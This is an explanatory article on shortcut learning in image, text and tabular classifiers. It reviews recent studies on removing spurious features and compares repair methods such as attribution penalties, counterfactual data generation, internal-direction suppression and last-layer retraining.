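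Alavi tested the theory on photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds and watermarks, using edited training pictures in which the background, the watermark, or both no longer predicted the label. Correcting only the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on photographs where only the background was misleading, and correcting only the background lowered it from 97.3% to 93.5% on those where only the watermark was. Yet accuracy in the worst group rose from 66.5% to 85.8% after correcting the watermark, to 93.4% after correcting the background, and to 98.2% after correcting both.

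The designer can distinguish lost support from increased reliance by changing the remaining shortcut in the old and new models and comparing the effects on the output. If the effects are equal, the new model relies on the shortcut no more than the old one did. The comparison needs to measure the change in output, because counting how often the predicted class changes can miss shortcuts. In another of Alavi's experiments, which had eight redundant shortcuts, a test that counted class changes found none of them in three of five runs, while a test that measured the change in output found all eight.

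Shortcuts don't always strengthen one another's effects, which matters when a designer removes one. *MiMu* (2025) suggests that a weak shortcut can sometimes reduce a model's reliance on a strong one, but describes the effect of interactions between several shortcuts as unknown. Alavi's theory explains some of these effects but assumes that the cues are independent given the label, and related hospital measurements seldom are.

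### When a suspicious feature carries real information

Removing a feature can also lower accuracy because the feature was useful. Designers run this risk if they delete every feature that doesn't cause the outcome.

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested that policy on 16 tabular prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. Each task had data from different populations or settings, so the researchers could train models on some and test them on others. They compared models that used all the features with models that used only features very likely to cause the outcome. In the diabetes task, those features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status.

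In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were at least as accurate as models with only causal features, within the margin of error, in the original settings and in new ones. In seven tasks, the causal-only models did little more than predict the most common answer. In the five tasks with features that were consequences of the outcome, such as high blood pressure in people with diabetes, adding those features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new settings.

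This is strong evidence against deleting features just because they are not causes, but much weaker evidence against deleting a known shortcut. The causal sets were often tiny (five of 7,491 features in two hospital tasks), so the comparison mostly measures how much performance drops when a lot of information is discarded. The differences between settings may also have been too small to break many associations. Nastl and Hardt's own simulations suggest that causal features do best only when those differences are large.

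Even a feature that fails in a new setting may be partly valid. Tanaka and colleagues note that the statistics affected by stretching a function's scale also carried information that stayed useful afterwards. Deleting those statistics removes this useful information along with the part that fails.

### How to read a fall in test accuracy

A small fall can mean that the repair failed. In the pneumonia example, the scores are:

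| Features available to the model | Ordinary test | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity, resolution and scanner type | 90% | 50% |
| Opacity and resolution | 86% | 50% |
| Opacity | 74% | 50% |

When the designer deletes scanner type, the model loses only four points because it uses resolution instead. It loses more when the designer also deletes resolution, but that loss would be worth accepting if the model had better medical information to learn from.

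Accuracy on the ordinary test can fall sharply even when a repair succeeds. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four planted shortcuts. The networks scored 99.2% on the ordinary test but 0% in the worst group, and using the animals alone would give an accuracy of only about 73%. Correcting all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%.

To interpret a fall on the ordinary test, the designer needs outside data and group accuracy:

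| Main cause of the fall | Accuracy on outside data | Accuracy in groups | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lost a shortcut | Usually rises | Rises where the shortcut misled the model and falls where it helped | The fall remains |
| The model lost real information | Usually falls | Can fall even where the suspected shortcut was misleading | The fall usually remains |
| The learner makes different guesses about unfamiliar cases | Can rise or fall | Changes unevenly | The fall tends to shrink |

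The newsgroup classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues fits the first row, since cleaning it lowered accuracy on the newsgroups but raised it on outside web pages. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found a similar pattern in two models that answer questions about images. With training on more examples that contained misleading associations, the models improved on such examples but got worse on ordinary ones. The models may have lost shortcuts that helped with ordinary images, although training on unusual examples could also have weakened other skills.

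The last column comes from another experiment by Khani and Liang, in which a network had to identify the left-hand digit in a pair. The spurious feature was the label of the right-hand digit, which usually matched the left. With 1,000 training examples, removing this feature lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%, and the gap shrank as they added examples. A designer without more data can train models with and without the feature on a quarter, a half and all of the existing examples to see whether the gap is closing.

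Differences this small are easy to misread. With 1,000 test cases and an accuracy of about 83%, the margin of error is 2.3 percentage points, more than twice the fall in the lipstick experiment. A difference can also have several causes. In the toxic comments example, removing the identity terms probably took away a shortcut, some real information and some agreement with biased labels.

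## What if the shortcut cannot be deleted as a feature?

A designer can't delete the background of a photograph or the style of a text the way they can delete a scanner column from a table, because these features involve many pixels or words. Instead, the designer can edit the training data, penalise the model for using marked regions, suppress the shortcut inside the network, or build the model on named concepts and remove some of them. In a 2026 comparison of repairs for image models, generating new training images that broke the spurious association worked best on average, but it needed a reliable way to judge thousands of images.

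### Why masking can leave a trace

In Clark and colleagues' photographs, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. If the designer covers every watermark with a black rectangle, the rectangle will predict the label exactly as well as the watermark did, so a retrained network can use it in the same way. Replacing an actor's name with a blank marker in film reviews has the same drawback if the name appeared mostly in positive reviews. Researchers had also added the plain blue padding that Lapuschkin and colleagues' network linked to aeroplanes.

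Covering the same corner of every photograph hides a watermark, as long as the watermark is always in that corner. A background is harder to cover, because the designer needs an accurate outline of the animal in each photograph, both for training and when the model is in use. The low resolution of a portable X-ray can't be covered at all, because it affects the whole image.

### Editing the data so that the shortcut stops predicting the label

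The designer can leave the watermark visible and make it equally common in both classes. Adding it to three-quarters of the unmarked cats would raise the share of cats with a watermark from 20% to 80%, the same as for dogs. The new watermarks have to look like the old ones, or the network could learn that a slightly sharper watermark means "cat". Done well, this could help a lot, since Clark and colleagues' networks did much better on balanced test images after training on images with evenly distributed watermarks.

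Some shortcuts, such as a person's age or a tissue stain, are hard to change by pasting something onto an image. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), one of the methods that Delzer and Bender tested, uses an image generator instead. A network meant to recognise smiling faces, for example, might rely on a watermark that is usually darker in images of smiling people.

1. The generator makes a small, realistic change to a photograph that switches the network's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling".
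2. A teacher, normally a human expert, judges whether the person in the new image is really smiling.
3. If the mouth has changed and the person is smiling, the designer discards the image. If only the watermark has become darker, the designer adds the image to the training data with the label "not smiling".
4. The designer retrains the network on the enlarged dataset, and can repeat the process.

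The network gets the added images wrong, so they tend to fill the groups in which the shortcut is misleading. The method can even create a group that was missing, such as smiling people with a faint watermark. The teacher only has to give the right label and doesn't need to know what the shortcut is. The designer can track progress by calculating how often the teacher agrees that the class has changed. This rate should approach 100% as the network improves.

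### Penalising attribution on marked regions

Another repair leaves the images alone and changes what the network learns from them. Somebody marks the irrelevant region in each image, and the training algorithm penalises the network for being sensitive to it. The original version, "right for the right reasons", dates from 2017. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, write its loss as

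ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x)‖² + β · ‖θ‖²

- ℓ(f(x), y) is the ordinary prediction loss for an image x with label y.
- ∇ₓf(x) is the gradient of the output for each pixel. The mask m is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 for relevant ones, and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel, so only the gradients in the marked region remain. The penalty is the sum of their squares, and λ sets its strength.
- ‖θ‖² is the sum of the network's squared weights. This is ordinary weight decay, which makes the output change more smoothly, and β sets its strength.

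### How a model can satisfy the penalty and keep the shortcut

The attribution penalty is circular because it uses the same attribution to identify the shortcut and to check whether it has been removed. Training makes the attribution small, but if the attribution doesn't reflect what the model relies on, the model can still use the shortcut.

The pneumonia model shows how. Treat the scanner column p as a continuous number and replace the formula 0.1 + 0.8p with

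f = 0.1 + 0.8 · (3p² − 2p³)

The output is still 0.1 for a fixed scanner (p = 0) and 0.9 for a portable one (p = 1), so every patient's prediction is unchanged. But the gradient is now 4.8p(1 − p), which is zero at both values, so the penalty is zero for every patient and a gradient map would show no reliance on the scanner. Switching the scanner entry would still change the output by 0.8, and the scanner's SHAP value would still be 0.40 or −0.40. After training with an attribution penalty, a designer should therefore check the repair by changing the suspect feature and seeing whether the output changes, not by looking at the attribution that the training minimised.

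Weight decay makes such steep curves less likely, but Ghitu and colleagues argue that it also makes it harder for the network to learn from relevant features. In one experiment, they kept weight decay fixed and reduced the share of training images with masks. Worst-group accuracy hardly changed for any method that used weight decay, so much of the improvement that earlier studies credited to the penalty may have come from weight decay.

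In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) point out that the two parts of the loss can also pull the weights in opposite directions, which slows training or leaves the network poorly trained. They trained networks on 10 to 1,000 simple drawings and tested them on new drawings that followed the same rule, such as pentagons pointing up or down instead of triangles. The gradient penalty beat ordinary training in only 5 of 14 comparisons.

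Their alternative switches between two steps. The network first learns from the labels as usual. It then receives a copy of the image with only the important region visible, and an extra layer learns to make the internal features of the full image resemble those of the copy. With 50 balanced training drawings of triangles, this raised accuracy on pentagons to 83%, compared with 71% for ordinary training and 60% for the penalty. These comparisons show that the penalty is a poor general way to teach a rule. They don't show whether it can remove a shortcut somebody has marked, because the drawings had no planted shortcut.

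LIME can supply the marks automatically. In *Explainability-Guided Defense*, Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026) flag image features that have a high LIME score but little support from a second network, as well as features whose scores are unstable. They then mask these features and penalise their gradients. The method is designed to resist inputs altered to fool the network, and it could miss a shortcut such as a watermark if both networks rely on it and its score is stable.

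### A penalty that covers nearby inputs

Ghitu and colleagues' version, "robustly right for the right reasons", makes it harder to hide a shortcut by penalising the largest gradient near each training example:

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over every change ξ of size at most ε

The mask restricts ξ to the marked region. In the scanner example, with ε = 0.1, the search would reach p = 0.1, where the gradient is 0.43, so the penalty would no longer be zero. But a model whose output changed only between p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 would still have zero penalty, so ε has to be large enough to cover realistic changes in the shortcut.

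Finding the exact maximum is too slow for most networks, so three methods approximate it. Rand-R4 takes the worst of several random changes, and Adv-R4 follows gradients to search for a bad change. Both can miss the true maximum. Cert-R4 calculates a range guaranteed to contain every possible gradient, which gives an upper limit on the maximum but may greatly overestimate it.

The table shows accuracy in the worst group:

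| Data | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Original penalty | Best robust version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Grey patch (planted) | 22.4% | 85.4% | 94.7% (Cert-R4) |
| Skin images | Coloured patch (planted) | 48.4% | 68.3% | 78.1% (Cert-R4) |
| Skin-cancer photographs | Coloured patches | 51.7% | 63.0% | 78.2% (Rand-R4) |
| Plant images | Material around the leaf | 52.5% | 64.8% | 82.3% (Cert-R4) |
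| Film reviews | Names (planted) | 0.1% | 64.7% | 83.0% (Adv-R4) |

The original penalty helped on all five datasets, despite its loophole, and the best robust version helped more. The last column somewhat overstates the benefit of the robust versions, because a designer wouldn't know in advance which one would do best. On the plant images, for example, Rand-R4 reached only 66.5%, and its results varied widely between runs.

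The quality of the masks mattered more than their number. Masks on 20% of the training examples could be enough. Enlarging the masks did the most harm because they then covered relevant features too, while shrinking them had little effect. A designer who is unsure where a shortcut ends is therefore safer marking too little than too much.

In a rare recent test of attribution-based repair on text, researchers put "spielberg" at the start of every positive film review in the training data and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. They inserted one of the two names at random in the test reviews. BERT relied on the names so completely that its average accuracy was 50%. To repair it, the researchers penalised the gradient with respect to the embeddings of the marked words. Adv-R4 also swapped in other suspect words to find those with the largest gradients, and average accuracy rose to 86.8%.

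This is good evidence that the penalty can work for individual words. But the suspect words came from an existing extraction method, so the experiment doesn't show that attribution would have found them. A model's reliance on writing style is harder to correct this way because there is no short list of words to mark.

### Suppressing the shortcut inside the network

A shortcut that covers many pixels may correspond to a single direction in the network's internal features. To find that direction, the designer labels some images according to whether they contain the shortcut (q = 1) or not (q = 0) and records the list of numbers a that one layer produces for each image. Delzer and Bender describe a simple estimate of the direction:

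v = cov(a, q) / var(q)

The images should all come from one class. Otherwise, v would also include differences between the classes, such as signs of disease.

P-ClArC, one of the methods they tested, scales v to length 1 and replaces a with

a − v · (v · (a − z))

where z is the average of a over images without the shortcut. This gives every image the same amount of the shortcut's direction, so later layers can't use it to tell images apart. If the designer then retrains the network, the earlier layers must stay fixed, or they could learn to represent the shortcut in another direction.

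This works well only if the shortcut's direction is at right angles to the directions of the useful features. Suppose a network represents opacity along (1, 0) and the scanner along (0.6, 0.8). Removing the scanner's direction also removes some medical information, because it shortens the opacity signal from 1 to 0.8. The loss grows as the two directions get closer.

RR-ClArC keeps the direction but trains the network not to respond to it, using the loss

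prediction loss + λ · (∇ₐf(a) · v)²

This is also a gradient penalty, so in principle it has the same loophole. Unlike a penalty on pixels, it doesn't require anyone to outline the shortcut in each image.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network may have learned the useful features but given them too little weight in its final layer. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) therefore retrains only that layer, using data with equal numbers of examples from every group.

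Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, provide some support for this assumption. They trained a network on bird photographs in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. It still recognised 34% of landbirds on water and 22% of waterbirds on land. A network that used only the background would have recognised none, so this one had learned something about the birds.

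They also found a limit to the repair, using skin-cancer photographs in which coloured patches appeared beside 47% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. For each neuron in the second-to-last layer, they used Grad-CAM to find the image region it responded to and calculated how much of that region lay on the patch. Some neurons responded almost entirely to the patch and others to the lesion, but some switched between the two from image to image. Turning off a neuron that switched would remove useful information along with the shortcut.

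The researchers added patches to malignant test images and compared the repairs:

| Repair | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 57% | 37% |
| Turn off patch neurons | 90% | 59% | 40% |
| Retrain last layer on balanced groups | 81% | 75% | 51% |
| Both | 81% | 77% | 56% |

Even with both repairs, the network missed 44% of the cancers with a patch beside them, compared with 23% of the others. Turning off neurons may be even less useful in vision transformers, another common type of image model, where Le and colleagues found it harder to identify neurons that responded only to the shortcut.

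### Removing named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for concepts that people can recognise, such as "hooked beak" or "beach", and then predicts the label from those scores alone. The designer can therefore delete a background such as "beach" as a feature. But, as with tabular data, the remaining features may act as proxies for the deleted one.

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, tested removal on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds and of cats and dogs. In both sets, the setting was a shortcut. They used two models, PIP-Net, whose concepts are groups of similar image patches, and Post-hoc CBM, whose concepts are words or short phrases. Their repair, CBDebug, has three steps after a person has marked the unwanted concepts:

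1. The old model scores every training image for those concepts, so nobody has to label the images by hand.
2. A separate classifier learns to tell the real pairs of concept scores and labels from pairs with shuffled labels. If it gives an image a probability η of being from the shuffled set, the image gets a weight of η/(1 − η) in retraining. A waterbird on a beach with η = 0.2 would have a weight of 0.25, and a waterbird on grass with η = 0.8 would have a weight of 4.
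3. The designer mixes pictures of unwanted concepts into images with low weights, for example by adding bamboo to a photograph of a waterbird on water, and retrains the model.

Six computer science graduate students each marked concepts for both models on both sets of photographs. The researchers then repaired the models according to each student's choices. The average worst-group accuracies were:

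| Model and photographs | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, then ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, birds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, cats and dogs | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, birds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, cats and dogs | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Removing concepts without retraining made Post-hoc CBM much worse, probably because it used only 10 to 30 concepts, which left few others to base predictions on. Ordinary retraining brought the shortcut back. After the students removed background concepts from the bird model, "water" and "bamboo" appeared among its top concepts. With CBDebug, the top concepts described parts of birds.

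The gain on birds with Post-hoc CBM is large but uncertain, since the standard deviation across sessions was 16 percentage points. Reweighting without the mixed images did slightly better there, at 55.6%. For birds, the students agreed on 98% of the PIP-Net concepts but only 51% of the Post-hoc CBM concepts, so written names did not make the choice easier. The instructions also explained shortcuts and said that some of the written concepts were potentially spurious. The sessions therefore show that people can help repair a model when they know it may be faulty, but not that they would have noticed the fault without being told.

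The researchers also used GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, to mark the written concepts. In a blond-hair recognition test where the person's sex was the shortcut, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

### Which repairs held up in the 2026 comparison?

Delzer and Bender's reproducibility study, from April 2026, compared five correction methods on the same faulty networks. The tasks and shortcuts were:

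- the brightness of a small square, with background brightness as the shortcut
- smiling faces, with the darkness of a watermark
- blond hair, with the person's sex
- cancer in tissue images, with the colour cast of each hospital's images
- the growth stage of ovarian follicles, with their size.

The first four datasets each had two versions. In the first version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of images. In the second, the shortcut appeared in half the images in one class and almost none in the other class. Each version had 1,000 images, and a rare group had only eight images for training and two for validation. The follicle dataset had 1,507 images and kept its natural imbalance.

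The table gives the average accuracy across the four groups in each test set, averaged again over all nine versions:

| Method | What it changes | What it needs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | Nothing | Nothing | 64.7% |
| DFR | Last layer | Shortcut labels for a balanced set | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with high loss | Shortcut labels for all training and validation images | 71.3% |
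| P-ClArC | Removes an internal direction | Shortcut labels for a representative sample | 75.2% |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises an internal direction | Shortcut labels for a representative sample | 78.9% |
| CFKD | Adds generated images | A correct class for each generated image | 84.1% |

CFKD performed best on six of the nine versions and was the only method that helped much with blond hair. But on one version of the tissue data, it didn't improve average accuracy, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not find the cause because they lacked the expert knowledge to tell whether the generated tissue was realistic. P-ClArC improved results on every version and usually took only a minute or two to retrain, so it may be a sensible method to try first.

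To test CFKD, the researchers used a network trained on balanced data in place of a human expert. A designer with a shortcut problem lacks such data. The researchers generated four images for each original, so a person would have had to judge about 4,000 images per dataset. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so an independent group still needs to confirm the method's lead.

DFR, however, was at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender reused training images to give every method the same data. Its developers recommend retraining on images the network hasn't seen. In most cases, the network already classified all 32 of the reused images correctly, so there was almost no error left to learn from. On the follicle data, which provided 372 images for this step, DFR raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%. A designer who plans to use DFR should set aside images from the rare groups before training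 the original network.

The methods that need shortcut labels became less reliable when the clustering method SpRAy supplied the labels. SpRAy labelled the squares almost perfectly, but it produced no usable labels for blond hair. Only 20% of the images it placed in one rare group of smiling-face photographs belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers usually had to draw the groups by hand on a plot. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC lowered accuracy on the follicles from 72.5% to 68.8%.

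SpRAy grouped the tissue images by a black bar that covered part of some images and happened to appear only in those of healthy tissue. The groups were useless for labelling the colour cast, but they exposed a possible shortcut that nobody had planted. SpRAy may therefore be more useful for finding possible shortcuts than for providing the labels a repair needs.

Choosing the final model was also difficult. With two validation images in a rare group, accuracy in that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a faulty model can happen to look repaired. The risk was greatest for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, because the researchers tried many settings for each and kept whichever did best in validation. Before trying many repairs, a designer should therefore collect more validation examples in which the shortcut is misleading.
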